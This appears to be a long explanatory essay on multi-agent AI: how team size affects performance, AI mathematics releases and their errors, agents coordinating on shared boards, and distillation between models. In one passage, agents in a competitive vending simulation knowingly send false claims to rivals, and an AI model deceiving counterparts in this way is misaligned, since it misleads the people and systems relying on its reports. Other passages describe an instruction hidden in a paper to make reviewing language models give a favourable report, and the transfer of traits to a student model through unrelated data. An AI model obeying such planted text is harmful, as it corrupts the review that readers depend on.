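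On Graph Node Classification, a team of ten averaged 79.0 points with a standard deviation of 8.5, and a lone agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. A budget of 100 agents buys ten attempts by teams or 100 attempts by lone agents. With the exact values, the expected best scores are

Teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

Lone agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7

The lone agents gain more from luck than the teams do, almost 30 points compared with 13, but they start so far behind that the teams still lead by about 13%. The measured lead was 17%.

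A single team of 100 makes one attempt, so it gains nothing from variation between attempts and its expected score is μ. It can beat ten small teams only if its average is higher than the likely best score among the ten.

The model also explains why small teams keep improving for longer than lone agents. Twenty agents are enough for two attempts by a team or twenty by a lone agent, and a second attempt usually helps more than a twentieth. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the teams' average score by 1.27% and the lone agents' by 0.64%.

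The model correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It predicts poorly when scores don't follow a bell curve. In a task about placing advertisements, some failed runs inflated the lone agents' standard deviation, and the model predicted that teams would do 28% worse, when they actually did 0.7% better. The measured results are uncertain too, because there were only ten or eleven teams per task, and the best-of-ten result can depend on one lucky run.

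A normal distribution has no upper limit, so in this model enough lone agents would match any team. On Graph Node Classification, it would take about 1,700 lone agents to match the 92.1 points expected from ten teams. Under this model, the teams needed far fewer agents to reach the same score, but they could not reach any score that enough lone agents couldn't.

KDA Chunk Forward is a better candidate for a task where teams can reach scores that lone agents cannot. The lone agents' scores clustered just below 12, which suggests a limit that more attempts would not exceed. The average team scored 13.1, and eight of the ten teams beat the best of 100 lone agents. More time might have helped the lone agents, but on Graph Node Classification, the only task where Wang and colleagues examined this, their average rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Every agent used the same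 model, so a better harness might still have taken a lone agent past the limit.

Teams can lose their advantage over lone agents when both use a stronger model. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams kept a clear lead at every budget on only two, the groundwater task and KDA Chunk Forward. Three tasks were ties. Lone agents were ahead by about one point on the formal mathematics exercise, where teams had their largest lead with the smaller model.

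Many weak agents can still be good value. For the price of five agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, Wang and colleagues could run eight teams of ten agents using Qwen, a smaller model. On the mathematics exercise, the teams scored 52.0, while the best of the five Sol agents scored 47.9. At equal cost, the teams won four of eight tasks. But the Sol agents worked alone, so this doesn't show that Qwen would win if both models worked in teams.

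All these results depend on a verifier, which picks the best team and the best submission within each team. Ten teams could write plans for reorganising a hospital, but someone would have to decide which plan was best, and might choose badly. On two of the 12 tasks, agents received no official score until the end and had to test their own work. Teams did 9% better on one and 2% worse on the other.

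### How much speed extra agents add

Economists have long studied how much faster a job gets done when more people work on it. A common formula is

Y = N^λ

where N is the number of workers and Y is their combined output compared with one worker's. They call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ is 1, nobody gets in anyone else's way and 100 workers produce 100 times as much as one. If λ is 0, extra workers add nothing.

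Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. He considers this very close to economists' estimates for human teams. If λ is 0.5, 100 agents work ten times as fast as one but use ten times as many agent-hours on the same job. If λ is 0.7, they work about 25 times as fast and use about four times as many agent-hours.

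Because λ measures the rate of work, it can't show whether a group will solve a problem that one agent never would. A constant λ is also only an approximation. It implies that every doubling of the group raises output by the same percentage, which can't continue if some of the work has to happen in sequence.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents building web applications from 1 to 32 and counted the tokens used. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the empirical optimum. But total tokens rose with every increase in the number of agents, so eight agents used more than one did to build the same application. The optimum is based on tokens per agent, so it is little evidence of which group did the best work or finished first.

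Adding agents may help more when a problem needs more reasoning than one agent can keep in its context. GPT-5.6 Sol can hold about a million tokens, after which software has to replace earlier reasoning with a summary. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord guesses that thinking for longer would bring smaller returns past that point, and that adding agents might become competitive.

He also objects that ten agents that each use 900,000 tokens can't read all of one another's reasoning, so they too have to exchange summaries, which may be no more useful than an agent's summaries of its own earlier work. Lin is more optimistic in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. He suspects that Cursor's large groups benefit more from uncluttered contexts than from working in parallel, though a single agent that cleared its context between tasks might get much of the same benefit.

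### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a large group of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. Ramez Naam, who writes about technology and the future, puts the group at around 10,000 agents working in parallel for 88 hours. That amounts to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

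Naam describes the problem as solved. It is one of the Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes of $1 million. The institute requires a published proof, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so OpenAI's proof can't qualify for one before September 2028.

Even if the proof is correct, the run doesn't show that 10,000 agents were necessary. According to Understanding AI, Brown, who gives most of the credit to the model, said he had no evidence that the problem needed that many and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried a smaller group for comparison because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

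If Ord's range for λ applies to this model and this problem, we can roughly estimate how long smaller groups would have taken. A group of 1,000 agents would have taken 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, and one agent would have taken between one and six years. Few developers would wait that long to learn whether a single agent could solve the problem, so on problems this large it is easy to think that adding agents made a solution possible when it only made it faster.

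### Naam's case for steep diminishing returns

Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems sooner, but he argues that they add much less to a group's ability to solve harder problems. He is mainly asking whether millions of AI researchers could improve AI at an ever-increasing rate. He starts from the many forms diminishing returns can take.

| Pattern | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|
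| Linear | Doubling the input doubles the output |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | Doubling the output takes 4 times the input |
| Power law with exponent 0.1 | Doubling the output takes 1,024 times the input |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase brings the same gain |
| Sub-logarithmic | Each tenfold increase brings a smaller gain than the one before |

Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger groups points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains in intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. Best-of-N with lone agents fits this pattern. In Wang and colleagues' model, going from 1 attempt to 10 raises the expected best score by 1.54 standard deviations, going from 10 to 100 adds 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.73.

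Forecasts of rapid self-improvement assume much larger gains from adding researchers. Naam cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another model, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software progress 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. With λ in Ord's range, doubling would multiply output by only 1.4 to 1.6. The gap grows with the number of agents. A million agents would produce 1,000 times as much as one agent if λ were 0.5, but nearly 200 million times as much under Chan and colleagues' assumption.

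Naam also mentions that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence about groups of agents, because a single agent can use many tokens and OpenAI's staff may have used most of their tokens for work other than experiments.

The main weakness in Naam's case is that the shape of a curve depends on how a test is scored. A score that can't exceed 100 has to flatten near that limit, whatever the group's ability. Both teams of 50 scored 100 on Graph Node Classification, so the test couldn't have detected any further improvement. Small gains near the top can also matter a lot, since going from 90% to 99% reliability removes nine out of ten failures.

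Naam's conclusion applies more strongly to the conceptual breakthroughs he thinks self-improvement would require. If an idea is beyond a model's ability, a million copies searching in parallel may all miss it. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his view as more arrives.

### Whether agents can learn to work in larger groups

The best reply to Naam is that most of the evidence comes from agents trained to work alone. Understanding AI suggests that λ could rise as developers get better at training agents to cooperate. λ may already be higher for AI research, much of which consists of long tasks where agents can check their progress. Park and colleagues found that teams help most on tasks of this kind.

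Training has led some agents to coordinate with each other. During an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams and divided up the work without being told to. The much smaller models in the *s3* experiments also learned to share their progress. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, a One Useful Thing writer who teaches management says he had expected that people would need to design organisations for agents with great care. He now thinks organising work is another thing AI can learn to do.

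Better coordination can help even without further training. When Cursor rebuilt its system for running groups of agents, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests on the SQLite task after four hours, depending on the models. The old version passed between 11% and 77% with the same models, although Cursor stopped the old version's worst run early. That run made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new version, and had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

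Most of this improvement was in speed. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the planner, the old version also passed every test eventually, but it needed more than six times as much code. With Opus 4.8 as the planner, the old version reached 97% and the new one 100%. How much a system gains from adding agents therefore depends partly on how it is engineered.

Neither training nor engineering can remove steps that have to happen in order. If 5% of a job is sequential, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent, a limit known as Amdahl's law. An AI researcher who needs the result of a week-long experiment before designing the next one likewise has to wait the week, whether she has ten assistants or 10,000. For work like this, λ would fall towards zero as the group grew, however well its members cooperated.

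Cooperation also can't supply a skill that every member lacks. Wang and colleagues used copies of a single model in each test, and OpenAI credits one unreleased model with the Navier–Stokes result. Unlike adding copies, adding agents with different skills might expand the range of tasks a group can do, although models from different developers often fail on the same tasks. The patchwork hypothesis depends on each new member bringing a new skill, and none of these large experiments tested a group that grew that way.

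## Passing results through public outputs

The agents in these large groups all worked for one developer on one task. Systems from different groups can still find, check and build on each other's published work, without direct contact or retraining.

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build. When a termite drops a pellet of mud, other termites are prompted to drop theirs beside it, and together they build a pillar that none of them has planned. Ants similarly leave scent trails to food. The scent evaporates, so a trail to an exhausted source soon disappears, whereas a false theorem on a website stays until someone withdraws it.

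### What a record can pass on

A public record can pass on facts, proofs, code, tools and written procedures, but not the skill that produced them. For example, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed result that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. If the result is right, a model that could never have found the proof can use a standard argument to show that the number of primes below x differs from its usual estimate by at most roughly x to the power 7/8. The model can then answer a question it couldn't answer before, but it is no better at solving other open problems in number theory.

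Programs come closer to passing on a skill, as when an agent uses a chess engine. Written procedures are less dependable because the reader has to be able to follow them. For example, a guide to circuit diagrams won't help a model that can't recognize the symbols.

Sharing saves money when checking a result costs much less than finding it. Suppose finding a result costs S, and looking it up and checking it costs v. If n systems need the result, they pay nS in total when each works alone, but only

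S + (n − 1)v

when the first one publishes it. With 50 systems, a search cost of $1,000 and a checking cost of $10, the total falls from $50,000 to $1,490.

Systems can also gain a joint capability through a public record of their results. Suppose system A can prove a lemma but not the theorem that follows from it, and system B can prove the theorem only if it is given the lemma. If A publishes the lemma and B finds it, together they have proved a theorem that neither could prove alone. To establish a real case, researchers would have to show that A could not have derived the theorem from the lemma on its own.

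### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by a model it had not released. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Other systems could read the manuscripts immediately, even though nobody outside OpenAI could run the model that wrote them.

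Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. With a Lean proof, another model can rely on a theorem without following the argument. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs without Lean verification.

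An error in one manuscript from OpenAI's release had already spread to two others. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong sign invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 families of results from the release, found other manuscripts that depend on unverified ones. It also lists several headline proofs that it did not check independently, including one of the Kakeya conjecture.

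Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty number theory manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal Lean check.

Other language models can't reliably check published results. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (ACS, 2026) reports that when its writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's release, the model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Either Sol rejected a correct theorem it could have used, or the public record contained a false one. A formal proof would let a reader find out which.

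A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Another system could therefore cite the theorem with some confidence, but borrowing a method from the paper would be risky.

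A later result shows how quickly AI systems can build on each other's work. In October, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private while assessing it, and released the Lean code first. According to the critical blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents within hours to write explanatory documents from the code.

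The same post argues that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the claim in the press release. According to a follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee assessed the pure Yang–Mills material mainly by comparing the Lean code with the claims in ordinary language.

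AI systems also draw on mathematics that people have published. Scientific American reports that the key step in a result by GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Astra may have looked up the papers or learned their ideas in training, and only looking them up would count as using the public record. AI results can also inspire further work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the company's May 2026 disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, with doing so, though this is the company's own account.

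None of these examples shows that a group did something none of its members could do alone. In the October release, some manuscripts depend on others, but the same model apparently produced both. Better evidence would be a model with different skills using a theorem from these manuscripts to prove something the original model could not.

OpenAI could make such a test easier by publishing the thousands of problems its model didn't solve, as Sutherland wants. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times. Other systems could then choose the unsolved ones. They could also avoid repeating failed approaches if OpenAI described them, much as the maze-searching agents in *s3* saved effort by reporting which branches they had already searched.

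### Truth and convention in networks of models

Most claims can't be checked the way Lean checks proofs, so an agent has to decide which of the outputs it reads to believe. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) studied how this can go wrong in groups of 32 agents. All the agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and judged whether climate claims were true. In each of eight rounds, every agent broadcast a message, read a limited number of messages from others and answered again.

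In the main experiment, Fukushima used four false claims and assigned each agent's first answer to control how many started out correct. Across 1,414 runs, groups reached the correct consensus less than half the time, regardless of how many agents started out correct. Even when 24 of the 32 agents did, the group reached the correct consensus only 28% to 45% of the time.

Fukushima first measured how single agents respond to messages. When an agent has read twelve messages, its chance of choosing the correct answer is approximately

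P = σ(h + 0.23c − 0.39w)

where c is the number of messages supporting the correct answer, w is the number supporting the wrong one, and h is the agent's leaning before it reads anything. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns the total into a probability. For a claim with h = 0.2, seven correct messages and five wrong ones give σ(−0.14), or about 47%. An agent that has read more correct messages than wrong ones is therefore still slightly more likely to answer wrongly.

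This happened because the agents tended to agree with whatever a claim asserted. When Fukushima rewrote the four false claims to deny the falsehoods, almost every agent ended up with the correct answer. Groups also reached the right answer on three true claims, even when only four of the 32 agents began with it.

Qwen3 8B, another small model, behaved differently. The outcome often depended on how many agents started out correct, and for one claim about 70% had to start out correct for the correct side to win. Fukushima's measurements of single agents predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions in a larger test. He found no sign of the tendency to agree in single agents running the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but he did not test groups of them. All these agents made snap judgements, so agents that can search for evidence might do better.

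He also reanalysed records released by El and colleagues of 6,400 groups of 32 agents answering factual questions. In all four models used, messages supporting the correct answer had no detectably greater influence than messages supporting a wrong one. Reading each other's answers can still help a group that is mostly right to begin with.

Some coordination problems have no right answer, and agents only need to make the same choice. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 to 200 agents played a naming game. Two agents at a time chose a name from a list and earned a reward if they matched. Each remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Groups could also develop a strong preference for particular names when individual agents had none, and a committed minority could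 make a group switch. Such conventions help systems use a common record, for instance by labelling files the same way, but a group can agree just as firmly on a false claim.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, studied 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from its first twelve days. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a harness that keeps an agent's memory and character in text files that the agent can edit. An agent that reads a useful post can therefore save a note that changes its later behavior without changing its model's weights.

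The forum became famous for posts in which agents seemed to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness or declare hostility to humans. Some commentators took these as signs of a machine society developing by itself, but in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li could not trace any of the viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent acting alone posts at fairly regular intervals, and instructions from a person disrupt that pattern.

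Lewis used the timing of posts to identify three agents whose output, in her view, could not have come from people controlling them. These agents adapted ideas from human culture for use in their work. One idea came from scholars of hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad, who judge a saying partly by the chain of people who passed it on. The agents used similar chains to vet downloaded skills and authenticate memories.

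This is evidence that agents can turn published ideas into procedures. But Lewis studied whether agents describe and revise their own operation, not whether they solved harder problems as a result. The *Superminds Test* experiments found no collective gain on a forum where most posts go unanswered, and agents can't build on solutions they don't read.

### The organisation of 1,200 agents

OpenAI's agents made far more use of a message board during the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to MINT Research's summary of METR's August report. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, many of them were working on closely related tasks, so they had a reason to read each other's messages.

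One agent became the main organiser and sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active. In nine of 30 randomly chosen cases, an agent had taken on work that led back to this organiser. The organiser had started from the findings of an earlier agent with the same task and a much smaller budget, so the research could continue beyond what that smaller budget allowed.

The agents also developed conventions. Two of them independently invented personal mailboxes, and others copied the idea. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, but inconsistently. One agent gave notice and looked for a precedent before overwriting an absent colleague's file, while another allowed only about forty seconds for objections. Agents also duplicated each other's work.

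After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents published keys for digital signatures, which let a reader confirm who wrote a message. They sent 429 signed messages that day. METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents made a more serious mistake about the test they were taking. They concluded from a published paper that the graders would examine how they had reached their answers, and much of the board's work followed from this belief. OpenAI had no such check, and later said that all this activity had not improved the agents' scores.

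These details are less certain than the size of the group because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the records, and its reports omitted evidence and contained errors. The incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can divide work through a shared record, but it doesn't show whether they solved anything that one agent with the same time and budget could not.

### How errors spread and what checking changes

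Both the sign error and the belief about the graders spread because later work took an earlier claim as given. An error can also begin with a misunderstanding of the record. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and colleagues repeated the claim. The problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. This was a useful literature search, but its users mistook the solutions for GPT-5's own work.

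Errors in the record itself are harder to spot. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that doesn't exist, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. About one paper in 277 contained such a reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, though that doesn't prove they caused all of it.

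A record can contain text meant to mislead its checkers. The same page describes a published paper with an instruction hidden in a figure for any language model reviewing the paper to give a favourable report. The publisher retracted the paper after a human investigator, Nick Brown, found the instruction in a preprint.

A simple calculation shows how much a good check could help. Suppose a result rests on ten earlier ones, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. All ten are right only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. Now suppose a checker accepts every correct result and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are wrong falls to

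(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.5%

and ten accepted results are all right about 95% of the time. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, made a practical version of this point about the October release, arguing that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

Outside mathematics, agents may not check at all, or may check the wrong thing. MINT Research describes an experiment by Zeyuan Li of MIT and colleagues in which 13 models ran competing vending businesses and sent each other 2,583 emails. Of the emails with a factual claim that a tool could check, only 20.5% came immediately after the sender had checked such a claim.

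Checking did not make the claims more accurate. They were false 44.1% of the time when the agent had just made a relevant check and 29.1% otherwise. This may be partly because agents used the wrong tool. Before making false claims about deliveries, they often looked at current stock, which can't show whether a past shipment took place. Some senders also knew their claims were false, according to records of their reasoning. These were private emails between competitors, who had more reason to mislead each other than researchers publishing proofs do. But a business agent can't use Lean to check a rival's claim about a delivery, and would need access to the shipping records.

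## Training on shared data and on other models' outputs

An agent can use another system's published proof without changing its own model. Published outputs can also change models, but more slowly. People post a model's text and code on the web, a crawler collects it, and a developer trains a later model on it.

Training can make models more alike in several ways:

- Developers train on the same human books, websites and code, so their models learn the same facts and some of the same mistakes.
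- A developer who is collecting human writing also picks up text that other models wrote.
- In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

Training on shared data and training on another model's outputs can be hard to tell apart from outside. In December 2024, users noticed that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sometimes called itself ChatGPT. It could have learned this through distillation or from web pages containing ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek's researchers wrote, in the version of their R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, that V3's training data included pages with many answers by OpenAI models, and that V3 might have learned from those models indirectly. They said they had not added such text on purpose.

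Models may also converge without sharing any data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that as vision and language models improve, their internal representations of the same things become more similar, even though one kind learns from images and the other from text. Huh and colleagues suggest this happens because the models are learning about the same world. That could explain why good models agree on right answers, but it is a weaker explanation for why they often give the same wrong ones. Those shared errors more likely come from shared data or similar training methods.

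### Machine-written text on the web

Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million of its pages from 2019 to 2026 for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of the pages collected in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

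The interval allows for mistakes by the AI-writing detectors. Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on pages from before 2022, when almost any page flagged as AI-written had to be a false alarm. The main detector flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, so the raw results would have been badly misleading.

The 24% figure covers every page in the archive, including those people wrote years ago. The share is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025, but gives no margin of error. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also reports about 35% among the pages in a July 2026 sample that were published after ChatGPT's release.

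This second estimate relies on the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date. Pew Research Center, which published the study, says these pages are not a random subset of the web. At most 1,500 of the 10,000 sampled pages had dates, so sampling error alone gives the 35% a margin of at least 2.4 points either way. Detector mistakes and differences between dated pages and the rest of the web add to that uncertainty.

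The studies disagree much more about English pages of all ages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 10% of them, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%, even though both used Common Crawl and the same main detector. That detector caught about 72% of AI-written English text in tests, so correcting for what it missed would raise the 10% only to about 14%. Part of the remaining gap may exist because Visokay and colleagues kept only the main text of each page and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of it. The true uncertainty is clearly larger than either study's margin of error.

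These figures don't measure the share of machine-written text in a training set, because developers filter web pages and add books, code and other material. Filters that favour well-known sites would remove a lot of machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues found such text on 11.6% of pages from the web's most central domains, such as WordPress and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected ones.

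Models that train on such pages probably pick up habits more than skills. Since 2023, em dashes have become about twice as common on new pages, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" have nearly tripled, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, but found no significant sign that the web was becoming less accurate or more uniform in style. A page of worked algebra solutions could still teach a skill, whoever wrote it, but developers have a more direct way to teach a model algebra.

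### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants a small model (the student) to solve algebra problems as well as a large one (the teacher). The developer gives the teacher thousands of problems and records its worked solutions. A program discards solutions with wrong final answers. The student then trains to predict the remaining solutions one token at a time. If the teacher's solution has "4" where the student gave "4" a probability of only 20%, training adjusts the student's weights to make "4" more likely at that point.

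A teacher model's probabilities contain more information than its answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed how to train a student model on them. A teacher that labels a photo "lynx" might give lynx a probability of 70%, cat 29% and lorry almost nothing. The student can learn from these numbers that a lynx looks like a cat, which it could not learn from the label alone.

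Training on recorded solutions has a weakness. The student sees only situations the teacher got into, so it may not know what to do after a mistake that the teacher would never make. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution and the teacher scores every token of it. *Open-MOPD* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities for each candidate token v:

δ(v) = ln p(v) − ln q(v)

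where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the teacher gives a token 60% and the student gives it 20%, δ is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the student more likely to choose it. If δ is negative, training makes the token less likely.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) notes that on-policy distillation takes more computation because the student has to keep generating new solutions, and that agents also need a live environment to act in. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. Commercial services usually don't provide these, so it works best when one developer owns both models. Ordinary distillation needs only recorded answers, so a developer can use it to learn from a rival's model without access to its weights.

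### What a student learns

Early results suggested that models trained on another model's outputs mostly learned its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models became better at following instructions, and human raters often judged their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's, mistaking a confident, well-organised style for ability. But the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

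Two years later, DeepSeek got a very different result when it trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with solutions by its R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's solutions, the model solved only 47.0%.

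The two results are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues used weaker starting models and mostly general conversations, which contain few examples of any particular skill. DeepSeek used hundreds of thousands of complete solutions after removing the wrong ones. Its student models also started with much more mathematical knowledge, so training on R1's solutions may have taught them to apply it. A student model can therefore gain real ability from a teacher, but it must start out capable and train on many good examples of the skill.

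Distillation into a small model may still lose some of the teacher's ability. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 28.9% of the same competition problems. A student therefore needs enough capacity if developers want it to keep all of the teacher's abilities.

### Combining specialists in one model

Developers now use distillation to merge specialist models into one. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models trained separately for software engineering, general agent reasoning, command-line work, web coding and general knowledge. A single student model then attempted tasks in each field, and the specialist for that field scored the tokens it produced.

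Simpler methods can cause what the report calls a see-saw effect, in which improving one skill damages another. Averaging the specialists' weights, for example, can weaken each one's strengths. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that even with on-policy distillation, a student can struggle to recover some of its teachers' abilities. It proposes starting from an average of the specialists and, during distillation, adding more of whichever specialist has skills the student is failing to learn. Across five fields, this recovered more of the teachers' ability than the usual approach did.

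Training a model on new material can also erase skills it already has. To prevent this in its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, the chip company Nvidia used an earlier version of the student as one of the teachers, for fields in which Nvidia had no specialist. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) adopts the same idea and lists DeepSeek among the other developers that combine specialists in this way.

In its report on the December 2025 model V3.2, DeepSeek writes that a model trained on the outputs of its specialist models scored only slightly below each specialist in that specialist's own field, and that further training effectively removed the difference.

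This is evidence against the patchwork hypothesis. The specialists divide capability among themselves, as the hypothesis requires, but their developer treats them as a temporary stage in building one general model. In most of the evidence, though, the specialists start as copies of the same model and belong to the same developer, which makes them easier to combine. Specialists from rival companies differ in architecture and in how they split text into tokens, so their probabilities are harder to compare. A developer could still train a model on their written answers, just as DeepSeek used R1's answers to teach other companies' models to reason like R1.

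### How quickly abilities spread

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is an indirect sign of how fast abilities spread. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

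The lag is longer for some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks also understate the overall lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But outside companies often run the open models in private tests, and if they run them badly, the lag will look longer than it is.

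We would expect a short lag if open developers were learning a lot from closed models' outputs. We would also expect one if they read the same research papers, trained on the same web pages and bought enough computing power to make the same discoveries a few months later. The variation in lag between skills is also ambiguous. The lag may be longer in cybersecurity because closed models refuse many requests there, which gives imitators less to copy, or because open developers put less effort into it. To isolate the effect of distillation, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with another company's outputs and one without.

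### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can sometimes learn things from its teacher that don't appear in the training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output containing anything but numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training.

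The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student started from different models. Cloud and colleagues explain why with a theorem, which is easiest to see for very small changes. Let d be the change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs on the training examples. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

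s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. The product of this change with the teacher's is

d · s = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the examples are about. If the two models start from different weights, the same change in outputs may require a completely different change in weights, and the guarantee no longer holds.

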